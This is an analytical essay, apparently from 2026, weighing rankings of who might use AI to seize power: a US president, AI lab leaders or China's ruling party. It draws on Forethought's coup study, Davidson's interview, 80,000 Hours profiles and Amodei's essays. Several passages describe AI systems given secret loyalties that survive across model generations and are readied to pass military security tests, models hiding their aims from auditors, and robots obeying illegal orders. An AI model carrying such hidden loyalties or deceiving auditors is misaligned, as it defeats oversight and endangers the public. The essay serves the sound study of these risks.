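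The government asked OpenAI for a delay, which makes personal hostility a less convincing explanation for government control over releases. Hostility may still have affected how the government used that control, since it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request. Another possible explanation for this difference is that Amodei had reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

### A licensing system without published rules

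On 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted it as a sign that people who wanted rapid AI development still controlled policy, which is close to what the capture reading would predict. The paper also noted that the order gave Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a role in deciding which models the framework would cover.

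The export controls came ten days later. By October the administration still had not published the framework. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. Conner's questions include which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

Conner had set out the dangers in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without published rules, an administration could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress is a think tank close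 to the Democrats. Conner nevertheless accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the political right, also saw a licensing regime. It argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that supposedly voluntary testing had become compulsory approval.

These events count against the view that technology companies have captured the government, because companies that had done so would not need its permission to release their main products. Technology companies had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and by late June some people in the industry missed Biden's kind of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Defenders of the capture view could correctly answer that the delays lasted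 less than three weeks and that the industry kept most of what it gained in 2025.

Procurement also doesn't explain the controls well, because nobody was selling the government anything. National security is a better explanation, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 gives some support for it. But national security doesn't explain why the rules stayed secret after the crisis had passed. Neither does competition with China, since delays to American models help Chinese developers.

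### Coalition, rivals or dependants

By 2026 the relationship looked most like one between a ruler and his dependants. The president or his officials could remove a model from the market, threaten a company's contracts and exclude it from government work. The companies could sue, bargain and sometimes refuse, but none could do similar damage to the president. A ranking of current power based on these conflicts would put the president above lab leaders.

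The companies' dependence on the government has limits. Courts protected Anthropic from the widest bans, and the government still needed SpaceX. The dependence also rests on laws, licences and contracts, which would matter less to a company whose AI was powerful enough to overcome the government's defences. A chief executive who secretly built personal loyalty into a model could look like an obedient supplier until the model was in use across the government. Rankings should therefore still list lab leaders separately, as Forethought's list of possible coup leaders does.

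Companies are also weak checks on a president when they compete to supply the same thing. Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without advanced AI, because the department had a deal with OpenAI by the next day. Every capable company would have to refuse to stop a president from using AI in a particular way. Davidson and Hadshar may still be right that competitors could expose hidden loyalties in each other's systems.

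The president and the lab leaders therefore do not form a single coalition. Musk attacked Stargate, Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted from every supplier, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. A more plausible coalition is a president and one willing company, where the president provides legal authority and the company provides the models. Rankings that list heads of state and lab leaders separately can omit this case, and a reader who adds their chances together may count it twice.

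The Anthropic conflicts came too late to affect rankings published before February 2026. Authors writing in 2025 could consider the contracts, the Intel deal and Musk's quarrel with Trump, but these were less clear evidence of whether the companies or the president had more power.

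## Rankings by researchers of AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the most detailed study of who might use AI to seize a state, names three kinds of people as the most likely to stage such a coup: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A frontier project builds the most capable AI systems, whether a company or a government runs it. Forethought published the study on 15 April 2025, less than three months after Trump created DOGE. In December 2024, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already warned about a US coup.

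The paper lists lab leaders first but doesn't explain the order or attach probabilities to it, so it is a shortlist rather than a full ranking. The list contains offices, not people or countries. In a footnote, the paper makes no claim about how many people in these positions would want to seize power. It therefore covers means and opportunity, not the motives of any particular president or chief executive.

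### Which actor each risk factor favours

The argument assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and it could control robots that replace soldiers. Many copies could also work at once, day and night. The paper cites an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between one million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³).

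Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which such AI would make coups easier. One is "singular loyalty", where AI systems openly obey the person in charge of an institution. In one scenario, military officials buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

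Nobody in this scenario has to be planning a coup at the start. The head of state has real authority over the armed forces, and it is normal to want reliable equipment. It is also difficult to specify when a machine should refuse an order, because in a constitutional crisis two authorities may disagree about what is legal, and the machine may know less about the situation than a human officer would. Singular loyalty favours heads of state most, because they can demand it in public and give respectable reasons.

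Davidson and colleagues think a secret loyalty like the one in Kastner's story would most likely serve an executive at a leading AI project, although it could serve a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. Once AI has replaced the company's human researchers, the chief executive could tell the AI researchers to hide a loyalty to him in the next generation of systems, which would then do the same to the generation after it. Eventually the armed forces would buy AI descended from these systems, or weapons that the systems designed. By then the tampering may be several generations old, and the systems may have been prepared for the military's security tests.

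AI models had been trained to conceal their aims by 2025, but researchers of AI-enabled coups describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. They also cite an experiment in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. The danger from secretly loyal models therefore depends heavily on how much access a company gives its auditors.

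The last risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's. This favours whoever runs the leading project. By default that is a lab leader, but it could be a president if the government merged the projects or demanded the best models for itself. A small lead could quickly become a large one. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. The leader could use this advantage to hack military systems, build weapons in secret, or get better advice than any opponent on winning elections and exploiting legal loopholes.

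Military officials could benefit from all three, but none favours them above everyone else. They also start from a weak position in established democracies, where military coups are very rare.

The researchers treat politicians and companies as comparable dangers in their recommendations. They want governments to supervise AI companies more closely and companies to write limits into their government contracts. They argued that a government could not change such terms on its own. In the dispute with Anthropic ten months later, the Pentagon could still punish the company and turn to a competitor, so the terms protected it less than the researchers had hoped.

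### What the study took from the events of 2025

The paper draws very little on US executive actions in 2025. Neither its notes nor its reference list mentions DOGE. The only 2025 event it cites is the Stargate data-centre plan, which appears in a footnote as evidence of how expensive frontier AI is becoming. According to the paper, rising costs are likely to leave fewer companies able to compete. It does not discuss what Stargate showed about relations between those companies and the president.

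One scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* resembles the news of early 2025. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president replaces staff with loyal AI and the courts allow it. The scenario is an illustration and does not specify a country, though a reader in April 2025 might well have thought of DOGE. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites research on democratic backsliding from 2016 and 2019 when it suggests that leaders might automate government to increase their own power. Its examples of relatively mature democracies that have slid backwards are Venezuela, Hungary and Poland.

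Part of the argument also predates DOGE. The study warns against merging AI development into a single project, for much the same reasons Davidson and Hadshar gave in December 2024. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research at a previous employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The study would probably have made much the same case if Trump had lost the election.

The study therefore meets neither condition for a shift in rankings. The researchers had not published an earlier ranking of actors, and the study does not give the executive actions as a reason for its list.

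### Likelihood and importance in different countries

Davidson compared countries as well as offices in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP. He thought that autocracies such as China and Russia faced a "very large risk" of an executive coup, because their rulers had already completed half or more of the necessary steps and could use their existing power to put loyal AI throughout the state. He sometimes felt that preventing this was a bit hopeless. Other countries could refuse to sell autocracies advanced AI, but he expected only a delay, since China would eventually develop its own and sell it to other autocracies.

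He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up", and gave the same rough figure for a takeover by AI itself. So he ranked the rulers of China and Russia above anyone in the US on likelihood.

Davidson acknowledged, however, that such a coup in China might only cement the existing system. A US coup, though judged less likely, would be a larger change because it would end a democracy.

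Discussing prevention, Davidson called the US the most important case. Earlier, he had argued that a US in which many groups hold power would probably not try to dominate the world, because some of those groups are committed to democracy, trade and allies such as Britain. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, whereas a dictator could order them all to charge as much as possible and could ignore everyone else's interests. The April study adds that very rapid AI progress might let the leading country dominate all the others, and that the US was in the lead, though China could be in future.

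Davidson also considered a harsher view, on which all that matters is who controls humanity's resources in the very long run, including those in space. On this view, a dictator in a weak country matters little, however terrible life is for the people there, because the US and China would probably divide those resources between them. Someone who agreed with everything Davidson said could rank foreign autocrats first by likelihood but an American coup first by importance.

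### Where the 10% comes from

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the US figure was not higher or lower. Davidson began with conditions he thought fairly likely: very few companies would develop superintelligence, their chief executives would face few effective checks, and those executives would want to increase their own influence.

Davidson was less sure about two further steps. An executive would have to decide to do something egregious, such as ordering that an AI be given a secret loyalty, before the world had put safeguards in place. The plan would then have to work technically. He suggested a 40% chance for each step, or 16% for both. An overall estimate of 10% would require the other, likelier conditions to have a combined probability of about 63%. Davidson did not calculate that figure and was only aiming for the right range.

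As he talked, Davidson noticed that he had considered only the company route, and he wondered whether to add the presidential one. He didn't give a number for it. If it were also 10%, and only one of the two coups could happen, his total estimate would double to 20%.

The calculation also does not account for the events of 2025, because neither of the 40% steps depends on who is president or on how strongly Congress and the courts resist. Someone who thought DOGE had made an American executive coup more likely would have to count that increase under the route Davidson left out.

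Earlier in the interview, he said that many commentators thought democratic backsliding was happening "to a very large extent" in the US, which he mentioned alongside Hungary and Venezuela to argue that executive coups were a realistic danger even before AI. He also said that Trump had run into friction with the military when seeking its help with protests, but didn't specify whether he meant 2020 or 2025. He used this to show how reluctant American soldiers are to break the law, and so how much could change if robots replaced them.

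These remarks come closer than anything in the April study to treating recent events as evidence about a US president, but they don't show a shift in his ranking. Davidson attributed the claim about backsliding to commentators, had no earlier estimate to revise, and didn't mention backsliding again when he explained the 10%.

Davidson's one example of a lab leader using AI for personal ends was Musk, who he said was changing Grok's instructions "in a totally shameless way" so that it would promote political views Musk liked. Musk had left DOGE more than two months earlier, and the example concerns his ownership of xAI, not his government role. It supports the claim that executives will use AI to gain influence, which Davidson already considered likely. It is much weaker evidence that an executive would take the egregious step, because people can notice when a public chatbot's politics change,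 and a slanted chatbot does not give its owner control of a state.

### Acting openly and acting in secret

The interview contrasts a president, who could act openly, with the head of a company, who would have to act in secret. A president could say that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief because that is how the chain of command works. Filan pointed out that unitary executive theory might support this argument. Davidson replied that a robot army loyal to one person would violate the intent of the Constitution, but its framers had never imagined such an army, and he was not confident that the text would make it illegal.

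Once the robots were in service, the president could gradually ignore more of the checks on his power and use force only against people who resisted. He might not need brilliant advice from AI, because the strategy is obvious. Davidson thought that 10% of the robots could be enough if the others did nothing during a crisis. Past coups have worked similarly, with a small group persuading the rest of the army that it had already won. Only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to the April study.

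In Davidson's example, the president already routinely punishes his opponents, which helps him push the policy through. Some of the Trump administration's conduct in 2025 fits this pattern, but Davidson did not make the connection.

A company head would have one clear advantage over a president, because he already has access to the best AI, while a president would have to intervene in a company's work to get exclusive use of it. But he would have to keep his secret long after the model was trained. Someone could keep a copy of the model and test it five years later with methods that did not exist when the company trained it. Employees might also run their own tests, and records of the training data might survive.

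A secretly loyal chatbot would also not control any weapons at first. Armed forces would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems in complicated combinations. The chatbot's successors would have to design all of these systems so that one person could eventually take control, without alerting contractors or military staff looking for Chinese interference. Davidson thought this might be impossible.

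Filan suggested another obstacle, which is that an executive who has just taught an AI to hide its loyalties should worry that it is hiding something from him too. Davidson was not convinced, because an AI that wanted to deceive its makers would have to work out alone how to pass their tests, whereas one with a planted loyalty could have a million AI researchers preparing it. The company could also hold back some tests so that the AI never practised them. But he accepted that an executive planning a coup would need to get his AI into the military before competitors did, and might hesitate if he feared losing control of it.

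Davidson said there were considerations on both sides and did not decide which route was more likely. News about courts, legislators and officials is relevant to a president's chances, because he succeeds if they fail to stop him. DOGE's access to federal databases is almost no evidence about a company head's chances, which depend on whether auditors and colleagues notice what he has done.

### Two versions of the 80,000 Hours profile

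In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published an account of the problem, *AI-enabled power grabs*, which drew largely on the Forethought study. In December, 80,000 Hours replaced it with *Extreme power concentration*, by Hadshar.

| | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of concern | One person or a small group takes control of economies, militaries and governments | A handful of people make all the important decisions about the future |
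| Main routes | AI developers seize control; military coups; political leaders entrench themselves | Power grabs; economic forces; interference with people's ability to understand events |
| Priority | No rating | Highest |
| Current politicians or lab leaders named as threats | None | None |

Political leaders became less prominent in the second version. The April version listed "autocratisation" as one of the three main routes, in which a leader, elected or not, would use AI for surveillance and law enforcement to defeat any challenger. The December version discusses the gradual slide from elected government to dictatorship mainly in a footnote, though the main text still warns that developers might train military AI to obey a head of state.

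The new material is more about companies and wealth. If AI companies provided most of a government's revenue, that government would have less reason to look after its citizens. People might also come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours says the experts it consulted disagree about which of the three dynamics matters most. It is particularly concerned about combinations of them, since wealth can buy political influence and confused citizens are less able to resist.

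The profile's emphasis moved towards companies during a year in which checks on the US president weakened. If DOGE had pushed presidents up the ranking, one would expect the opposite. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the change also matches Hadshar's own views. Both versions came out after DOGE began, so comparing them can't show a shift from before 2025.

The priority rating is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The April version had none, so 80,000 Hours may have become more worried or may just have finished its assessment. It bases the rating on the scale of the possible harm, the few dozen people working on the problem and some signs that they could make progress. It does not mention DOGE or Trump. Despite the top rating, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because badly planned efforts could make things worse.

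### Hadshar's wider view

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that she and Davidson disagree about how central deliberate power grabs are. She thinks wealth and people's ability to make sense of events deserve more additional attention than he thinks they do, although he takes both seriously.

In the future United States she describes, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger state payments, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs privately decides foreign policy and investment. No one needs to stage a coup in this scenario, and the people who gain most resemble company owners more than presidents.

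Hadshar also described more direct seizures of power, one by a chief executive who uses secret loyalties and another by a head of state whose AI officials help him cancel an election. When her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked why nobody would stop the head of state, Hadshar answered that AI might already have replaced the officials who would object. She added that backsliding might already be under way, with or without AI, and that a lot would depend on whether a country's institutions were already compromised. She was speaking about countries in general, but if she is right, weaker checks in 2025 make a later AI-enabled coup by a US president easier.

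Strong institutions may give less protection against the economic route. Hadshar compared AI with oil, which tends to make governments less accountable because they no longer depend on taxing their citizens. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil, either because its institutions were already strong or because oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, by her estimate, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. She expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. If the second explanation is correct, even excellent courts and an independent legislature might not protect a country, and the damage done to institutions in 2025 would make less difference to the outcome.

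Hadshar was describing AI more advanced than that of 2025. She said that if AI never improved, she would expect power to become only moderately concentrated, within the historical range.

### Stated reasons for caution about names

Davidson told AXRP that it helps researchers to be explicit about coups by presidents and lab leaders, but that this language is often unhelpful elsewhere because it sounds extreme and adversarial, like an accusation against individuals. He prefers to talk about "system integrity", meaning that an AI system does what its makers say it does and nobody has tampered with it. For executive coups, he would talk about checks and balances or the rule of law.

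80,000 Hours is more worried that publicity could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which people try to seize power because they expect others to do so first. The profile's footnote on executive coups also describes the line between backsliding and a coup as "blurry and political", which helps explain why the profile does not say whether any current government has crossed it.

These are reasons to choose words carefully, but they aren't evidence that the authors privately hold a different ranking. Davidson was willing to name both Trump and Musk in a long conversation. When Filan asked him directly about the risk in the US, he could have said that recent events had made the president the main danger, but he talked about company executives and Grok instead. Caution may explain the wording of the 80,000 Hours profile, but it is a less convincing explanation of what Davidson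 left out of his estimate.

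## Rankings that place China first

Davidson thought an AI-enabled coup was more likely in an autocracy than in the US, but he gave no full ranking of actors. Dario Amodei gave one in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He could take into account all the events of 2025, including Trump's creation of DOGE, and he still put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first.

### Amodei's ranking

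In his ranking, Amodei assumes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies. He thinks such AI could be only a year or two away. He worries most about its use for autonomous drone swarms, surveillance that detects disloyalty in everyone's communications, propaganda from AI agents with years of information about their users, and strategic advice better than any human adviser's. Rulers with these tools would depend much less on people who might refuse their orders.

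Amodei looks at who has the most access to AI, who starts with the most political power and who has a history of repression. He then lists four kinds of actor "in order of severity".

| Place | Actor | Reason for concern | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CCP | It runs an autocracy with high-tech surveillance, and China is the country most likely to overtake the US in AI | China is still behind, especially in making advanced chips |
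| 2 | Democracies competitive in AI | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around its safeguards | Laws and norms against using the military and intelligence agencies on citizens |
| 3 | Non-democratic countries with large data centres | Their governments could seize the data centres and the AI running in them | Most do not develop leading models themselves |
| 4 | AI companies | They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

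Amodei's term "severity" could mean likelihood, harm or both, and he does not separate them. He says the CCP has the clearest path to an AI-enabled totalitarian state, which is mainly a claim about likelihood. He also fears that a country with a large lead in AI could conquer others, which is about harm.

Second place goes to a kind of government. It must refer largely to the US, which leads in AI, but Amodei does not mention a president in this entry or distinguish the White House from the intelligence agencies. The entry therefore does not show how dangerous he considers any particular American official.

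Amodei ranks AI companies fourth and last, whereas Aschenbrenner treated lab leaders as a greater danger than the US government, and Davidson and colleagues listed companies first. Amodei's main example is a company that brainwashes its users. He does not discuss secret loyalties in his entry on companies. These would let a chief executive use the state's own systems instead of building an army, which avoids the limitation that keeps companies in fourth place. Anyone who finds that route plausible has a reason to rank them higher. Amodei heads Anthropic, a US lab that could benefit from keeping chips away from Chinese competitors, and critics mentioned by The Decoder accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, but this does not make his reasons wrong.

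### Limits on democratic governments

Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

Amodei doubts that existing American law is enough to prevent mass surveillance with AI. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

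Autonomous weapons and strategic advice are harder cases because democracies may need them to defend themselves or countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan. Amodei mainly fears that a handful of people could control a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests closer oversight, possibly by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants companies to promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

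These proposals show that Amodei takes the risk of an American abuse of power seriously. But he also wants democracies to gain military superiority through AI, and they might acquire the weapons before anyone enacts the limits. A month after the essay came out, the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms restricting mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei acknowledged that some democracies were backsliding, but he presented democracies as the safer holders of powerful AI and did not rank them among the threats. In 2026 he put them second on an explicit list of threats, and he now describes democratic governments as possible perpetrators.

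The difference between Amodei's two essays is weaker evidence that he changed his mind. The 2024 essay was about the benefits of AI and did not list any dangerous actors, democratic or otherwise. The later essay is about risks, and he might have written the same list in 2024 if he had chosen that subject. China's position did not change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the later essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

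Amodei includes democracies mainly because AI could do the work of the people whose refusal to cooperate now protects citizens. He adds that some safeguards "are already gradually eroding in some democracies", but does not say which ones. His discussion of who might seize power does not mention DOGE, Trump or the dismissal of officials.

On 20 January 2026, Anthropic's CEO told an interviewer in Davos that it was "crazy" to sell advanced chips to China, as the Trump administration was preparing to do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His criticism fits a ranking with China first, because he objected that US policy would help the CCP.

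On 26 January, the day Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on the essay, protests were growing over the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Amodei wrote on X that day that "the horror we're seeing in Minnesota" made the essay's emphasis on democratic rights at home particularly relevant, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Amodei, Hoffman Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026). In an NBC interview that evening, he supported arming democracies against autocracies but said democracies must also uphold democratic principles at home. He added that Anthropic had no contracts with the immigration enforcement agency, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic and OpenAI chiefs criticise ICE actions, express support for Trump*.

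The post is the best evidence that American events influenced how Amodei presented his argument, but it doesn't show that they determined the ranking. He said the events in Minnesota made an existing emphasis more relevant, and he had probably written most of such a long essay before the shooting. Those events also differed from the ones in 2025 that might have raised the US in a ranking, such as DOGE's access to data or the president's claims of control.

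Amodei may not have given all his reasons. Semafor's *Silicon Valley divided over response to Minneapolis shootings* (2026) noted that he and Sam Altman combined their criticism with praise for Trump, apparently to avoid angering the White House. Ma (2026) reported that a month later, after Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, Amodei was still stressing that the company was patriotic.

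That dispute did not lead Amodei to publish a new ranking either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in mid-2026, he proposed more detailed limits on the US government. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, perhaps through an off switch controlled by judges, and the government could not use them against Americans. Officials could no longer buy data from private companies for bulk surveillance. Anyone facing government legal action would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government used against them.

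*Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, but it does not rank them or mention the Pentagon dispute. It still recommends a coalition of democracies that denies chips to its adversaries, though members would now have to reject AI-powered repression. In a May 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic continued to single out the CCP as the regime most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule.

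Amodei's writing shows growing attention to abuses by democratic governments, but it does not show that the events of 2025 changed his ranking. He published no list before the one from 2026, and he did not give those events as a reason for it.

### Rival states in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Some strategists give domestic actors even less attention. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. Their paper came out in March 2025, when DOGE was already at work, but does not mention DOGE or Trump.

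Hendrycks and colleagues fear that one country could use superintelligence to gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete control over its rivals. AI might locate nuclear submarines or make a missile shield possible, so that other countries could no longer threaten to retaliate. A smaller advantage, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys an enemy's infrastructure, could let a state dominate others even without neutralising their nuclear weapons.

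Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to prevent an AI monopoly by sabotaging each other's projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would start by spying on a threatening project. It could then secretly damage the AI's training, launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and, as a late resort, bomb the data centres. Because a large data centre is hard to hide or defend, they think any country that tried to gain a monopoly should expect to fail.

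Hendrycks and colleagues' main example of such an attempt is a US congressional commission's suggestion of a government project, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence. They warned that China would see the facility by satellite and would not wait for the US to dictate terms. They also wanted China to help keep AI chips away from terrorists, much as the US and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear materials.

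*Superintelligence Strategy* treats China as the most worrying rival. If China invaded Taiwan, the West would lose its main source of advanced chips, and China could gain a decisive lead in AI. But the paper's reasoning applies to every state. A country with a monopoly on AI would endanger the others even if it were a democracy, and the paper does not say that only China could use AI surveillance to build a permanent totalitarian regime. It is therefore a weak example of a ranking that places China first. It puts foreign rivals ahead of domestic actors without comparing how likely each is to seize power.

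Hendrycks and colleagues briefly discuss how AI could be abused domestically in a late section on political stability. They note that AI makes unprecedented surveillance and censorship possible. They also think the owners of data centres could capture most of the gains from automation, and that a government could share this wealth and later take it back. They propose giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or rent out. People could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour.

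This proposal addresses the central problem in AI-enabled coups, which is that coup leaders no longer need ordinary people's cooperation. It would work only if the government could not override the keys. Foreign sabotage also can't be relied on to prevent a domestic coup. China would have a strong reason to disrupt an American project that threatened its survival, but much less reason to stop a president who used AI only to control Americans.

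### The case for China

China's rulers would face very few obstacles to concentrating power with AI. One party already controls the government, the army and the courts, and no national election can remove it. It also has a working mass surveillance system that AI could improve. An American president would first have to defeat or get around the courts, Congress and state governments. Davidson made a similar point about autocracies in general.

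The CCP also has the technology. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic judged that Chinese labs were "not far behind" American ones in model intelligence and that a shortage of computing power held them back. It added that the party was already using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. Evidence about motive is therefore stronger for China than for the US, where most of the feared uses are still hypothetical.

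China has few internal checks, so there are also fewer warnings. Americans learned about DOGE's unauthorised data transfers because a lawsuit led the government to correct its statements to a court. A Chinese plaintiff would have little chance of forcing such an admission from the party, so outsiders could easily underestimate how far it had gone in concentrating power.

AI surveillance may not work as well as rulers hope, which would weaken the case for ranking China first. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that tries to predict who will threaten the regime flags some harmless people and misses some real opponents, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Citizens also learn to hide their views, and officials manipulate the figures.

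Errors are hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose 14,000 people in a population of 1.4 billion are planning serious resistance. A system that identifies 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag 13,860 opponents and about 14 million innocent people. Punishing everyone flagged could create new opponents. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* likewise suggests that tools of control may cause the discontent they are meant to suppress.

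More capable AI should make fewer mistakes, and replacing officials with AI would remove some of the people who now manipulate the figures. A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can also tolerate many false alarms. The dilemma is a good reason to doubt that AI will make the CCP secure soon, but it isn't evidence that anyone else is closer to unchecked power.

### American capability and Chinese aggression

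The US lead in AI is a better reason to doubt that China should rank first. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a two-country race in which the US was still ahead in May 2026, both in developing the best models and in deploying advanced computing power. Whoever seized the American government could therefore gain more power over the rest of the world than the CCP could.

Amodei's criteria support this objection. The US has the most access to AI and, by most measures, starts with the most international power, so China clearly ranks higher only for its history of repression. He also thinks AI could help build better AI, which might let the leading country increase its lead until no other country could catch up. He uses this to argue that an autocracy must not take that lead, but it would also make an American dictator more dangerous.

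Whether China ranks first depends partly on how likely it is to overtake the US in AI. Suppose the leading country can dominate all the others, and the US has an 80% chance of leading and China 20%. If a Chinese lead has a 95% chance of producing a global dictatorship, the chance of one based in China is 19% (20% × 95%). A dictatorship based in the US would be equally likely if a leading US had about a 24% chance of falling to a dictator (19% ÷ 80%). If the US instead had a 90% chance of leading and China 10%, that threshold would fall to about 11%.

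Davidson very roughly put the chance of a coup in the US at 10%, which is below both thresholds but close to the second. The numbers behind the thresholds are invented and leave out the possibility that neither country dominates. But the example shows that a person can rank China first while thinking an American lead much more likely, and that a small change in either estimate can reverse the order.

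Another objection is that autocracy alone does not make a country dangerous to others. On this view, how a government treats its own citizens is an internal matter, and foreigners should worry about whether it attacks or coerces other countries. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP. Democracies also use force abroad, as the US did when it captured Venezuela's president. If the US builds AI weapons because it expects Chinese aggression, China may see them as a threat and build its own, making both countries less safe.

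This objection is right that evidence of the CCP repressing Uyghurs is not evidence that it plans to conquer the US, though Amodei puts the two claims together. But the ranking is about unchecked power over people, and 1.4 billion people live in China, so repression there matters even if it never spreads. It may also spread without a war. PRIO reports that China sells surveillance equipment to other countries and supplies them with its methods of digital control.

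*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests replying instead that a rival's intentions matter less once it has overwhelming power, because intentions can change. This is as good a reason for China not to rely on America's restraint as it is for America not to rely on China's, so it supports preventing any country from gaining a monopoly more than it supports ranking China first.

Defenders of the ranking can also reply that even a damaged American democracy is far less repressive than China. Freedom House still scored the US far above China after the decline of 2025. This is strong evidence of how the two governments treat their citizens now, and of how many more restraints an American leader would have to dismantle. It is much weaker evidence of how an American government would behave after someone had used AI to escape those restraints.

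## How far the events justify moving domestic actors up

Neither Davidson nor Amodei cited the events of 2025 in placing American actors where they did, and they may have been wrong to leave those events out. How far the events should move a ranking depends more on how likely they would have been under a president who was never going to seize power than on how alarming they were.

### Updating with odds

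Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest to apply with odds. A 3% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the events of 2025 were three times as probable under a president who would later use AI to seize power as under one who would not, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 leaves the hypothesis as likely as it was before, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

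Suppose that at the end of 2024 an observer put the chance of an AI-enabled seizure of power at 10% for China's leadership, 4% for a US lab leader and 3% for a US president. These figures and the likelihood ratios that follow are invented. The chances are separate, so raising one does not lower the others. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises the president's odds from 0.031 to 0.093, a probability of 0.093 ÷ 1.093, or about 8.5%.

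| Likelihood ratio | President's new chance | President's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Third |
| 1.36 | 4% | Level with the lab leader |
| 3 | 8.5% | Second |
| 3.6 | 10% | Level with China's leadership |
| 4 | 11% | First |

Even weak evidence would raise the president to the lab leader's level in this example, but overtaking China would take much stronger evidence. The starting figures matter as much as the evidence. An observer who started with 20% for China would need a ratio of about 8 to rank the president equal to China.

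### Events that people already expected

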